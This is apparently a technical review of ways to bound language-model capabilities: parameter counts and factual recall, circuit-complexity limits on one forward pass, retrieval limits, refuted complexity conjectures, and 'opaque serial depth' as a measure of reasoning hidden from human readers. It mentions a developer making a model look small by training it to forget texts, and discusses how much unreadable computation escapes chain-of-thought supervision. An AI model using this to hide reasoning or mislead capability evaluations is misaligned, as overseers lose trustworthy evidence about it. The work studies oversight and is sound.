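Both methods infer a model's size from how much it recalls. If each parameter holds at most *c* bits, a model that recalls *F* bits of incompressible facts must have at least *F*/*c* parameters. Refusals, gaps in the training data and forgetting can reduce *F*, so a model may be much larger than this minimum. Li found that Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions at one level of obscurity, while its predecessor refused 15%, and that Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower overall than its predecessor. Nikolić warns that a developer could make a model look small by training it to forget famous texts.

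An upper bound on capabilities needs the opposite inference, from a model's known size to a limit on how much information it can store. That limit is *cN* bits, where *N* is the number of weights, which anyone who has them can count, and *c* is 16 for a proof or roughly 2 to 4 for an estimate. Li's fitted line describes the typical recall of models of a given size, so it shouldn't be used as this limit. A version of Nemotron with 70 billion parameters scored as well as the line predicts for a model with about 490 billion. Treating the line as a ceiling would have underestimated that version's score by around 13 points.

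### Why skills escape the limit

Developers who make inability arguments usually care about what a model can do as well as what it can remember, and a skill may take up very little space. For example, there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, and a table of all their products would contain roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ bits. The weights of GPT-2 Small, at 32 bits each, come to less than 4 × 10⁹ bits, yet Deng and colleagues trained it to multiply such numbers almost perfectly without writing out intermediate steps.

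It did not memorise the table. A short procedure can solve an enormous number of instances, and the counting bound applies only to the description of the procedure. The grid-based network with 321 parameters showed that this description can be tiny for multiplication, but nobody knows how short it can be for most other skills.

The record of the past few years suggests that it can be much shorter than current models make it look. A group at Tsinghua University proposed a way of tracking this in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They define a model's capability density as

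$$\rho = \frac{N_{\text{effective}}}{N_{\text{actual}}}$$

where $N_{\text{effective}}$ is the number of parameters that a reference series of models would need to get the same benchmark scores. A model with 2 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3. The "law" is an observed trend, an exponential rise in the highest density among open models. As *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) recounts, the fit used 29 models and gave a doubling time of about 3.3 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls about twelvefold in a year. (The computation needed for training has fallen too, which affects bounds based on training compute.)

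Density is only as meaningful as the benchmarks used to measure it. *Densing Law of LLMs* acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute ability, so its measure is relative. Models can also score higher on a benchmark because their training data have come to resemble it. But the improvement is too large to dismiss. Li cites 7-billion-parameter models from 2026 that match 70-billion-parameter models from 2023 on reasoning tasks. Across 30 open-weight models, Li also found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month at constant size. At that rate, a 33-billion-parameter model would score about 24 points higher than one of the same size from a year earlier.

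This is a problem for any rule of the form "models below a certain size cannot do this". Someone who tested every model with 7 billion parameters in 2023 and found none that could answer a given kind of question would have learned something about that year's training methods, but not what 7 billion parameters can do.

Factual recall has improved much more slowly, if at all. Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to see whether newer ones recalled more facts than older ones of the same size. If the Densing Law applied to facts, scores would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. They rose by 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, which includes zero. Ten models with published results on SimpleQA, another test of factual recall, showed a similarly flat trend.

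The likely explanation is that better training finds shorter procedures, whereas an arbitrary date or name has no shorter form. The small effect of reasoning before answering fits this account. Across 30 pairs of models, reasoning raised scores in Li's study by only 2.3 points on average, and it did not help with the most obscure facts. However, a model that refuses to answer gets no credit for what it knows, so if newer open models refuse more often than older ones, the scores would miss some of the progress in recall. Refusals would have to increase a lot, though, to hide a trend ten times the size of the one Li measured.

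Parameter count gives a fairly stable limit on how many arbitrary facts a model can store, but it indicates very little about how well the model can reason with them. Many worrying tasks require both facts and reasoning, and a model that can search the web does not have to store the facts itself.

### Limits on computing many features at once

Skills must take up some space in a network, and for one kind of computation there is a theorem about how much. Researchers describe what a layer of a neural network does in terms of features, which are properties it detects in the input, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. The layer holds its results in neurons, each of which is a single number. It can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons, which is called superposition. This works as long as only a few features are active at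 once, and the number of features can then in principle grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

If a network could *compute* features as cheaply as it can represent them, its size would hardly limit it at all. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that it cannot. In one of the problems they consider, a network receives *m* input features and has to produce *m′* output features. Each output should switch on exactly when two particular inputs are both on. The choice of pairs is arbitrary, so there are about $(m^2/2)^{m'}$ different versions of the task. A fixed architecture needs a different set of weights for each version, and the counting argument for keys applies again:

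$$Nb \;\ge\; \log_2\!\left(\frac{m^2}{2}\right)^{m'} = m'\,(2\log_2 m - 1)$$

With a million inputs and a million outputs, the weights need about 39 bits per output feature, or 39 million bits in total. Gemma 3 1B's 16 billion bits would be enough for at most about 290 million inputs and the same number of outputs.

By the same result, a layer with *n* neurons and an *n*-by-*n* grid of weights, each stored in a fixed number of bits, can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ such features, far fewer than it could represent. Adler and Shavit show that limits of this kind hold for any architecture, even if the network makes mistakes on some inputs. They also construct networks that come close to the limit, so the theorem cannot be improved much.

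The theorem limits how far a developer can shrink a network that computes many unrelated features, whether by removing weights, rounding them or training a smaller model to imitate it. Like the bound for keys, it applies only when the connections are arbitrary. If they follow a pattern, as in multiplication, a short rule can specify them all.

Applying the formula to a dangerous skill would also require an estimate of *m′*, the number of unrelated features the skill needs. Adler and Shavit mention that Anthropic researchers identified about twelve million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude larger. Nobody has a comparable count for designing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network, so the formula can't be applied to those tasks.

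## Architecture and the problems one forward pass cannot solve

A procedure can take up little space in the weights but need many steps to carry out. The architecture determines how many steps fit into one forward pass. A longer prompt gives each layer more positions to process in parallel, but it does not add layers. If a problem requires a chain of dependent steps that keeps growing with the input, the chain should eventually become too long for one forward pass.

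A bound of this kind would hold for every setting of the weights and every prompt, so fine-tuning could not remove it. To prove one, researchers need a precise account of what a fixed number of layers can compute.

### A forward pass as a shallow circuit

Complexity theorists describe such computations as circuits, made of gates that each compute one bit from other bits. The size of a circuit is how many gates it has, and the depth is how many of them a signal passes through on the longest route to the output. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if it can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The gates can be AND, OR, NOT or majority, and each can read any number of bits. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count in a single step.

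Because TC⁰ circuits can count, they can also sort, divide, and multiply two long numbers. Language models' trouble with multiplication is therefore not evidence of the TC⁰ limit, and the 99% accuracy that Deng and colleagues reached on nine-digit numbers without written steps does not contradict it.

In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that TC⁰ circuits can compute anything that a transformer computes in one forward pass. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, take this theorem as their starting point. It assumes that, as the input length *n* grows:

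- the number of layers stays fixed
- the number of positions, and of values at each position, grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*
- each value has at most on the order of log *n* bits.

The last assumption matters because a network with that much precision can average over all *n* positions accurately enough to count. If the number of bits doesn't grow with the input, and the network rounds after every operation, its forward pass is in a smaller class, AC⁰, which has no majority gates. Real models have fixed precision, but 16 bits can distinguish 65,536 values, more than the number of tokens Gemma accepts, so it is safer to assume the network can count.

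Chaining a fixed number of shallow circuits gives another shallow circuit, so the theorem extends to any procedure that runs the network a fixed number of times. He and colleagues point out that this covers padding the prompt with filler tokens, which add width but not depth, and feeding a hidden vector back into the network for a fixed number of rounds. The theorem does not cover a chain of thought that grows with the problem, because each written token adds a pass.

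### Composing rearrangements

The standard example of a problem that should be too deep for one pass is the word problem of the group A₅, which consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The input is a list of *n* of these rearrangements, and the answer is the single rearrangement with the same effect as carrying them all out in order. A random guess is right one time in 60.

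Five objects start in the order ABCDE. The rearrangement *p* moves the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1. The rearrangement *q* does the same with places 3, 4 and 5. Doing *p* and then *q* gives CAEBD, while doing *q* and then *p* gives EABCD. Counting how often each rearrangement occurs is therefore not enough to find the final order, although counting would be enough if the task were to add up movements of a clock hand.

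A problem can depend on order and still be easy for shallow circuits. Many groups in which order matters break down into a fixed number of parts in which it doesn't, and a shallow circuit can work through those parts by counting. Mathematicians call these groups solvable, and A₅ is not one of them because it does not break down into smaller parts.

The obvious way to combine *n* rearrangements is to keep a running result and update it *n* times. A quicker method combines neighbouring pairs simultaneously, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 3 rounds for 8 rearrangements and 10 rounds for 1,024. The number of rounds can therefore be much smaller than *n*, but in every known method it still grows with *n*.

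NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with two-input gates and a depth proportional to log *n*. It contains the A₅ word problem, and Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem is as hard as any in the class. If TC⁰ circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. Most researchers believe they differ.

This only implies that a shallow circuit gets some inputs wrong. To show that it can hardly beat guessing, He and colleagues adapt an argument by Miles and Viola. Take any list $g_1, \dots, g_n$, pick random group elements $h_0, \dots, h_n$, and replace each $g_i$ by $h_{i-1}^{-1} g_i h_i$. In the product, every *h* except the first and last cancels:

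$$(h_0^{-1}g_1h_1)(h_1^{-1}g_2h_2)\cdots(h_{n-1}^{-1}g_nh_n) = h_0^{-1}\,(g_1g_2\cdots g_n)\,h_n$$

The new list is completely random whatever the old one was, yet anyone who knows its product can recover the original answer. Suppose that a shallow circuit did slightly better than guessing on random lists. One could then take any list, randomize it in many ways, run a copy of the circuit on each version in parallel, convert the outputs back into answers for the original list, and compare how often each answer came up. The right answer would stand out, and the whole procedure would still be shallow. A shallow circuit could therefore solve every list, which contradicts the conjecture.

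### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it:

$$\mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C \in \mathcal{C}_n(d,s)} \Pr\left[C(x,r) = y(x)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_n(d,s)$ is the set of all circuits with depth at most *d* and at most $n^s$ gates, *x* is a random question of length *n*, *r* is a string of random bits that the circuit may use, and *y*(*x*) is the right answer.

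The necessity theorem concerns a model that has written a chain of thought. Suppose someone replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler or a restatement of the question, and then makes the model answer. The model's accuracy can be no higher than the ceiling, for some *d* and *s* that depend on the model and the replacement. This holds because the answer now depends only on the question and the replacement text. A shallow computation produces that text and one forward pass produces the answer, so a shallow circuit could have given the same answers with the same probabilities.

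This theorem does not depend on the conjecture that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, because it only compares the model with the ceiling, whatever the ceiling is. The proof that the ceiling is 100% for solvable groups does not depend on the conjecture either. For A₅, He and colleagues use the conjecture to show that the ceiling is 1/60 plus a vanishing amount. The usual form of the conjecture gives that figure for infinitely many input lengths, so they assume a slightly stronger form to get it for all sufficiently large lengths.

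They also need the conjecture for the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. A random guess is right one time in 120, but the ceiling on accuracy is 1/60, because a circuit can count the rearrangements in the input that take an odd number of swaps. Whether that count is odd or even determines which half of the group contains the answer.

Under fixed precision, we can prove a limit without any conjecture for the task of telling whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Håstad proved that AC⁰ circuits beat a coin toss on random strings by at most a margin that shrinks almost exponentially with the string's length. This limit depends heavily on the precision assumption, because a network precise enough to count can solve the task easily.

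A proof that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ seems far off. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes proving strong lower bounds against general TC⁰ circuits as a central open problem. It also shows that working directly with neural networks does not avoid the difficulty, because a few ordinary artificial neurons can imitate a threshold gate, which generalises the majority gate. A proof that a specific yes-or-no function requires ever deeper networks, at any reasonable size, would therefore also show that the function lies outside TC⁰.

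### Erasing the written reasoning

To test the predictions, He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to write out the running result after each rearrangement. On A₅, these models got every answer right for lists of up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced this chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, around the guessing rate of 1.7%. After reinforcement learning, models that scored 71% to 80% with their chains still fell to the guessing rate without them.

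These results agree with the theorem, but they could also arise because the models never learned to answer without a chain. The same models also dropped to chance accuracy on the solvable groups, where the theorem permits a perfect score. Separate models that never wrote a chain scored only 25% on one of these groups at length 128, because they did not learn the shallow circuit that solves it.

Another result looks like a training failure. When the models wrote down the running result only after every few rearrangements, they did no better than guessing, even though four-layer models in a separate experiment could combine about 30 rearrangements in one pass.

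The larger models failed well before any plausible depth limit. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the A₅ problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object. With its full chain of thought, the largest model got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight. Without a chain of thought, no model exceeded 3% at any length, even for the group that works like a clock. A two-layer network trained for the task can easily combine four rotations.

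Erasing the chain of thought lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and three smaller DeepSeek models. On two years of the AIME, a harder competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 69 and 82 points. When the researchers kept the first quarter, half or three-quarters of its chain on the 2024 AIME, it scored 13%, 33% and 60% respectively. The kept text already stated the right answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases, so the model was probably copying most of the answers it got right.

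Nobody knows the highest score that one forward pass can achieve on these benchmarks. The 13% to 33% that the models kept on MATH-500 without their written reasoning are only lower bounds. The large losses show that these models depend on that reasoning, but a differently trained model with the same architecture might not.

### How many document sets a vector can pick out

Some architectural limits apply at specific sizes. Search systems often use a retrieval model, which turns each document and each query into a vector (a list of *d* numbers). The system scores each document by multiplying its vector with the query's vector entry by entry and adding up the results, then returns the documents with the highest scores. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller et al., 2025) proved that for any *d* there are combinations of documents that no query can retrieve, however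 good the model is.

In one dimension, for example, each document is a single number, so a positive query ranks the largest numbers first and a negative query ranks the smallest first. With 46 documents there are 1,035 possible pairs, but only two of those pairs can ever be the top two results.

The general theorem uses a table with a row for each query and a column for each document. Each cell is marked plus if the document is relevant to the query and minus if not. The number of dimensions must be at least the table's "sign rank" minus one, where the sign rank is the lowest rank of any matrix with the same pattern of signs.

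To see how this works at larger sizes, Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without a language model, and looked for the number of documents at which they could no longer make every pair retrievable. Extrapolating from small dimensions, they estimated this number at about 500,000 for 512 dimensions, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096.

These figures describe how well an optimiser did and are not upper bounds. With exact arithmetic, four dimensions are enough to retrieve any pair from any number of documents. Give document number *t* the vector $(t, t^2, t^3, t^4)$. To retrieve documents *a* and *b*, expand the polynomial

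$$-(t-a)^2(t-b)^2$$

and use its coefficients for $t$ to $t^4$ as the query. Leaving out the constant term changes every score equally. The polynomial is zero at *a* and *b* and negative everywhere else, so those two documents come top. The catch is precision, since the numbers soon become too large and the relative gaps between scores too small for 16-bit values.

The counting argument used for stored keys gives a firm bound once precision is limited. A query vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each can take at most $2^{16{,}384}$ values, but there are about $2^{20{,}800}$ ways to choose 2,000 documents from a million. So for any fixed set of document vectors, almost none of those choices can be returned as the top 2,000 results, however the model is trained.

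Weller and colleagues also built a test with 50,000 documents and 1,000 queries, each with two relevant documents from a group of 46. The best single-vector models found fewer than 20% of the relevant documents in their top 100 results. These models had up to 4,096 dimensions, and the researchers' extrapolation implies that far fewer would be enough, so the low scores are probably due more to training than to the number of dimensions.

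### Bounds that lost their support

Attention compares every position in a text with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Newer architectures such as Mamba replace attention with operations whose computation grows more slowly. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) derives a limit that applies to all such replacements, because the limit depends only on the total amount of computation.

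In one version of the document similarity problem, each of *n* documents is a string of 0s and 1s that records which keywords it contains, and the task is to find the least similar pair. Checking every pair takes on the order of $n^2$ steps. If a conjecture about a different problem holds, no method can find the pair in $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps for any fixed ε above zero, provided the number of keywords is a suitable multiple of log *n*. A single attention unit can at least detect whether some pair of documents has no keyword in common. The attention weight between two documents shrinks by a factor of $n^3$ for each keyword they share, so a single pair that shares none noticeably changes the output.

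The conjecture was the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). It concerns *k*-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most *k* variables. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. According to SETH, the best possible saving over this disappears as *k* increases. For every ε above zero, there is some *k* for which the problem needs about $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps.

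In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted it with algorithms found by AI. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time for every fixed *k* as

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so for large inputs it falls below $(1-\varepsilon)n$ for any ε less than one. Theorems that assume SETH therefore no longer limit real networks.

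Some of them can rest on a different conjecture. The orthogonal vectors (OV) problem is to decide whether a list of *n* strings of 0s and 1s includes two that never have a 1 in the same place, much like deciding whether any two documents in a collection have no keyword in common. The OV conjecture is that no method solves this in $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps when the length of the strings is a large enough multiple of log *n*.

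SETH implies the OV conjecture by an argument of Williams that *puzzling evidence* (2015) describes. The argument splits the variables of a SAT problem into two halves and lists all $N = 2^{n/2}$ settings of each half. Each setting gets a string with a 1 for every condition it fails to satisfy. One setting from each half together solve the problem exactly when their strings never have a 1 in the same place. A method that found such a pair in $N^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps would solve the SAT problem in about $2^{n-\varepsilon n/2}$ steps, which SETH rules out. Nobody has an argument in the other direction, so the fast SAT algorithms do not provide a fast OV algorithm. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) confirms that the OV conjecture is still open.

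Chukhin also proves a version that doesn't rely on a conjecture. Circuits of any fixed depth made of AND, OR and NOT gates need at least $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ gates to solve the OV problem when the strings are somewhat longer, with a length that is a fixed power of log *n*. This limits a network whose forward pass takes little compute only if such a circuit of similar size can compute that forward pass. Networks that can count may not meet that condition.

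A month before the refutation, Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) published another result in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*. They studied how well attention can be approximated when the values being averaged lie between 0 and 1. In that case, always answering ½ is never wrong by more than ½. They proved that, if SETH holds, no method substantially faster than quadratic time can guarantee a smaller error on every input once the vectors reach a certain modest size.

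The proof relies on the difficulty of finding an approximately closest pair of vectors in two lists. Chen and Williams showed in 2019 that this problem is about as hard as OV, so the result should also be provable from the OV conjecture. The result concerns the worst input, and Haverbeck and colleagues acknowledge that fast approximations can work well on typical inputs.

| Bound | Assumption in the paper | Standing after October 2026 |
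|---|---|---|
| Alman and Yu, least similar pair, exact or approximate | SETH or OV conjecture | Holds if the OV conjecture does |
| Alman and Yu, most similar pair, exact | SETH or OV conjecture | Holds if the OV conjecture does |
| Alman and Yu, most similar pair, approximate | SETH in the theorem, with the OV conjecture added for pairs drawn from two lists | Holds for two lists if the OV conjecture does |
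| Haverbeck and colleagues, approximating attention | SETH | Stated support gone, probably recoverable from the OV conjecture |
| Chukhin, OV on circuits without counting | None | Unaffected |

The OV conjecture now has less support. Besides SETH, it had some support from the Hyperclique Hypothesis, which concerns finding tightly connected groups in generalised networks and implied that OV is hard for longer strings. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refuted the hypothesis in November with a proof due almost entirely to AI. However, Brunner and colleagues note that the recent algorithms do not refute a version of SETH that allows conditions of any length, and Williams's argument connects this version to OV with longer strings.

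Otherwise, the main evidence is that people have long looked for a faster method without finding one. The hypotheses that failed within weeks of each other in late 2026 had the same kind of support, so a bound that rests on the OV conjecture deserves less confidence than it did a year ago. The conjecture that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ was not among those refuted, but it is also unproved.

### Inputs of practical length

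Even if every remaining conjecture is true, theorems like these apply only beyond some unspecified input length. He and colleagues must fix the depth and size of their circuits to define a ceiling, because a large enough circuit can store a table of all the answers for any single length. The theorem implies that a network of fixed depth fails on A₅ beyond some number of rearrangements, but that number could be 50 or 50 million.

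Their small transformers could follow about 8 rearrangements with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. These models wrote no chain of thought, but they were trained with the correct running result at every position. A network with better weights might follow more rearrangements with the same number of layers. Combining neighbouring pairs takes only 15 rounds for 32,000 rearrangements, which is about the most Gemma 3 1B could accept at one token each. The theorem allows a network with a few dozen layers to carry out one round per layer, and such a network could solve the A₅ problem at every length it accepts.

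The refutations have the same weakness. Chukhin reports that one of the other hypotheses refuted in October held that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about $n^2$ steps. The new method takes $n^{1.9992}$. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps, even if each step takes the same time. A similar method for OV would remove the remaining support for most of Alman and Yu's results without making any subquadratic architecture noticeably better at comparing documents. Ruling out a task for a particular model at a particular input length requires counting the sequential steps that its layers can perform.

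## Measuring the serial depth of real models

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to count those sequential steps. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through text a person could read. In an ordinary language model, such a chain starts at the tokens the model reads and ends at the next token it writes, so the model's opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

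Layers differ in how many sequential steps they perform, so counting layers is a simpler but less exact way to measure serial depth. An attention layer performs more sequential steps than multiplication by a weight matrix, and it is unclear whether an operation that only rescales values should count as a layer.

### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the network as a circuit whose gates handle whole numbers or fractions at a fixed precision, instead of single bits. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or transforms one number, for example by taking its square root. Each gate counts as one step. The depth of a network $f_\theta$ with weights θ is then

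$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\;\max_{P \text{ in } C}\; \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

where *C* ranges over all circuits of reasonable size that compute the same function as the network, and *P* over the paths through each circuit. The size limit excludes circuits that look up every answer in a table.

Nobody can search through all the equivalent circuits to find the shallowest. But any one of them gives an upper bound on the depth, and the network's own program already describes one. The algorithm measures that circuit:

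1. Mark the points that a person can read. In a standard language model, these are the tokens.
2. Start at a readable point and trace back through every operation that contributed to it, stopping wherever the trace reaches another readable point.
3. Add up the steps along each route and keep the largest total.

Most operations take one step or none. A sum of *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, because the circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on until one number is left.

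For example, a tiny network might have one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

- The first hidden layer has only one input to multiply, so it takes 1 step for the multiplication and 1 for removing negatives, which makes 2.
- The second takes 1 step for the multiplications, 2 for adding four numbers and 1 for removing negatives, which makes 4.
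- The output takes 1 step for the multiplications and 2 for the sum, which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Making a network wider adds little depth. With a thousand neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, each sum would take 10 steps instead of 2, and the total would be 25.

### The depth of Gemma

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the most recent 512 tokens, and each of these layers takes 169 steps. The other four cover the whole text and take 151 + 2 log₂ *T* steps each, where *T* is the number of tokens. The text length counts twice because attention first adds up scores over all the tokens and then averages information from them. Looking up the input tokens and scoring the candidates for the next one takes another 48 steps, so the total is

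$$4{,}370 + 8\log_2 T$$

At the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, this comes to 4,490. Going from 512 tokens to the maximum adds just 48 steps.

| Model | Layers | Depth worked out by hand | Depth from the automatic calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its serial depth is only 2.6 times as large. The calculator, a program released by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, takes a few seconds, while checking a new architecture by hand can take hours. Its figures are about 28% too high because it analyzes the network's program as written and doesn't account for shortcuts, such as including a constant in a sum that the network is already computing.

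Both methods need only the architecture, so the figures hold for any weights.

### Other architectures

The depth of a standard transformer stays low because information flows only up through the layers and forward from earlier tokens to later ones at the layer above. It can return from the top layer to the bottom only through a written token. Other designs remove that restriction. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens, *D* the number of values at each position, and *K* the number of hidden reasoning steps or revisions.

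| Architecture | Longest unreadable path | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One pass through the layers | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network | Up through the layers and along the whole text | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Latent reasoning | *K* complete passes | *K L* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Text diffusion with readable drafts | One pass | As for a standard transformer, plus a small term for the length of the draft |
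| Text diffusion with unreadable drafts | *K* complete passes | *K* times as much |

A recurrent network carries a hidden state from each token to the next. If such a network had 26 layers and processed 32,768 tokens, the path along the text would have over a thousand times as many stages as the path up through the layers. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final internal vector straight back into the first layer instead of choosing a token after each pass. A thousand such steps in a model the size of Gemma 3 1B would give a depth of about 4.5 million. If a model can also store unreadable vectors in a permanent memory and build on them later, neither its size nor the length of the text limits the depth.

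Serial depth is defined by the shallowest equivalent circuit, so a network that processes tokens one at a time is not necessarily deep. For example, Mamba usually runs as a recurrent network, but an equivalent calculation processes all the tokens in parallel, and its depth grows only logarithmically with the number of tokens.

A text diffusion model writes a whole block of tokens at once, starting from random ones and revising them all repeatedly. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, measured one that Google DeepMind built from Gemma 4 26B A4B. Between revisions, DiffusionGemma passes on its draft and, for each position, a vector that blends the candidate tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If nobody can read these vectors, 48 revisions form one unbroken chain with a depth of up to 608,016. This is 28.6 times the 21,235 calculated for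 the matching Gemma model. If they are readable, the chain breaks at every revision, and the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma model. (DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the larger figure is about three times too high for typical use.)

Engels and colleagues tested which ratio was more appropriate by restricting each blend to its eight most likely tokens, or to tokens with a probability above 3%. Neither restriction lowered the model's scores on programming, mathematics and science tests. With the probability cut-off, most of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final text, at that position or nearby. The top eight were harder to interpret, because when the first token had a high probability, the other seven were fairly arbitrary. This is decent evidence for the lower ratio in DiffusionGemma, whose design pushes the vectors towards the representations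 of ordinary tokens. Engels and colleagues warn that a differently trained model might use its vectors in less readable ways.

DiffusionGemma can build on its own drafts whether or not a person can read them. Readability matters for supervising the model, but a bound on what the model can achieve before finishing a block of text has to use 608,016 in both cases. For the same reason, opaque serial depth does not limit what an ordinary language model can do with a chain of thought.

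Comparing designs by the calculator's figures also requires care, because the figures are upper bounds and a higher one need not mean a deeper network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,096 for a mixture of experts with 91 billion parameters, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and concluded that mixtures of experts are probably shallower. But their mixture of experts had only 28 layers, and they evaluated it on texts of 512 tokens. Engels and colleagues used the same calculator on two Gemma 4 models and got the opposite ordering, with 21,235 for the 26B A4B, a mixture of experts, and 13,750 for the 31B, which is not one.

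### Deciding what counts as readable before training

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let whoever does the calculation choose which points count as readable. One test they suggest is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning by looking at the text, but a developer can only run this test after paying to train the model.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, published a stricter definition, first on its blog in September 2026 and then as a paper. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a point as a readable break under these conditions:

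- The model first learned to produce its output there by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The output still consists only of tokens that got their meaning from that training.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data, such as a coded copy of its internal vectors.

They also exclude any point through which training sends error signals backwards, because that would treat the token as an adjustable internal value. A developer can check all these conditions from the architecture, the training plan and how the model will be run. Later training on tasks or instructions does not normally change the result.

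Because the definition settles in advance what counts as readable, its classifications can differ from what people can actually read. A model's written reasoning still counts as readable even if reinforcement learning turns it into gibberish. Conversely, DiffusionGemma counts as deep because its blended vectors are not ordinary tokens, even though Engels and colleagues could replace them with a few tokens without loss. The definition does handle the multiplication experiments by Deng and colleagues sensibly. Training GPT-2 Small to multiply without written steps did not make it deeper, because the model only learned to use its existing layers better.

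Sheffield and colleagues also allow more work in each step. A gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and the circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. Several of the earlier steps then merge into one, and the depth of Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 to 1,954. The network is the same in both calculations, so a depth figure means little without the list of operations that count as one step. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

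$$\text{depth} \approx L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\right)$$

where *d* is the number of values at each position, *S* is the text length and the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, very close to the detailed count.

None of the open-weight models that reason in ordinary text has a serial depth above 17,000 by this measure. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If training compute keeps rising fivefold a year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to rise by only about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

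Some of the serial depth that Sheffield and colleagues count is harmless. In each of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two rescaling procedures of 100 steps each, which adds 12,200 steps in total. Each procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it could hardly contain any hidden reasoning. They acknowledge that counting these steps is a flaw in their definition.

### The missing lower bound

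Gemma 3 1B has a serial depth of at most 4,490. To prove that it cannot do a task in one pass, one also has to prove that the task needs more than 4,490 serial steps, however the calculation is arranged. Researchers can work out an upper bound on depth for any published architecture, but they have very few proofs that a task needs more than a given number of steps.

One lower bound on the number of steps a task requires is easy to prove. Each step combines at most two numbers, so a result that takes *d* steps can depend on at most $2^d$ inputs. If the answer to a task depends on all 32,768 tokens of a text, the lower bound is 15 steps, which is far below 4,490.

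Complexity theorists believe that many tasks need far more depth than this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit of reasonable size can do this in a depth proportional to log *n*. But this limit, like those on TC⁰ circuits, doesn't give a minimum depth for a problem of a particular size. For *n* = 32,768, log₂ *n* is 15, and 15 cubed is only 3,375. A planning problem that fits into Gemma's prompt could therefore need more depth than log *n* and still take no more than 4,490 steps.

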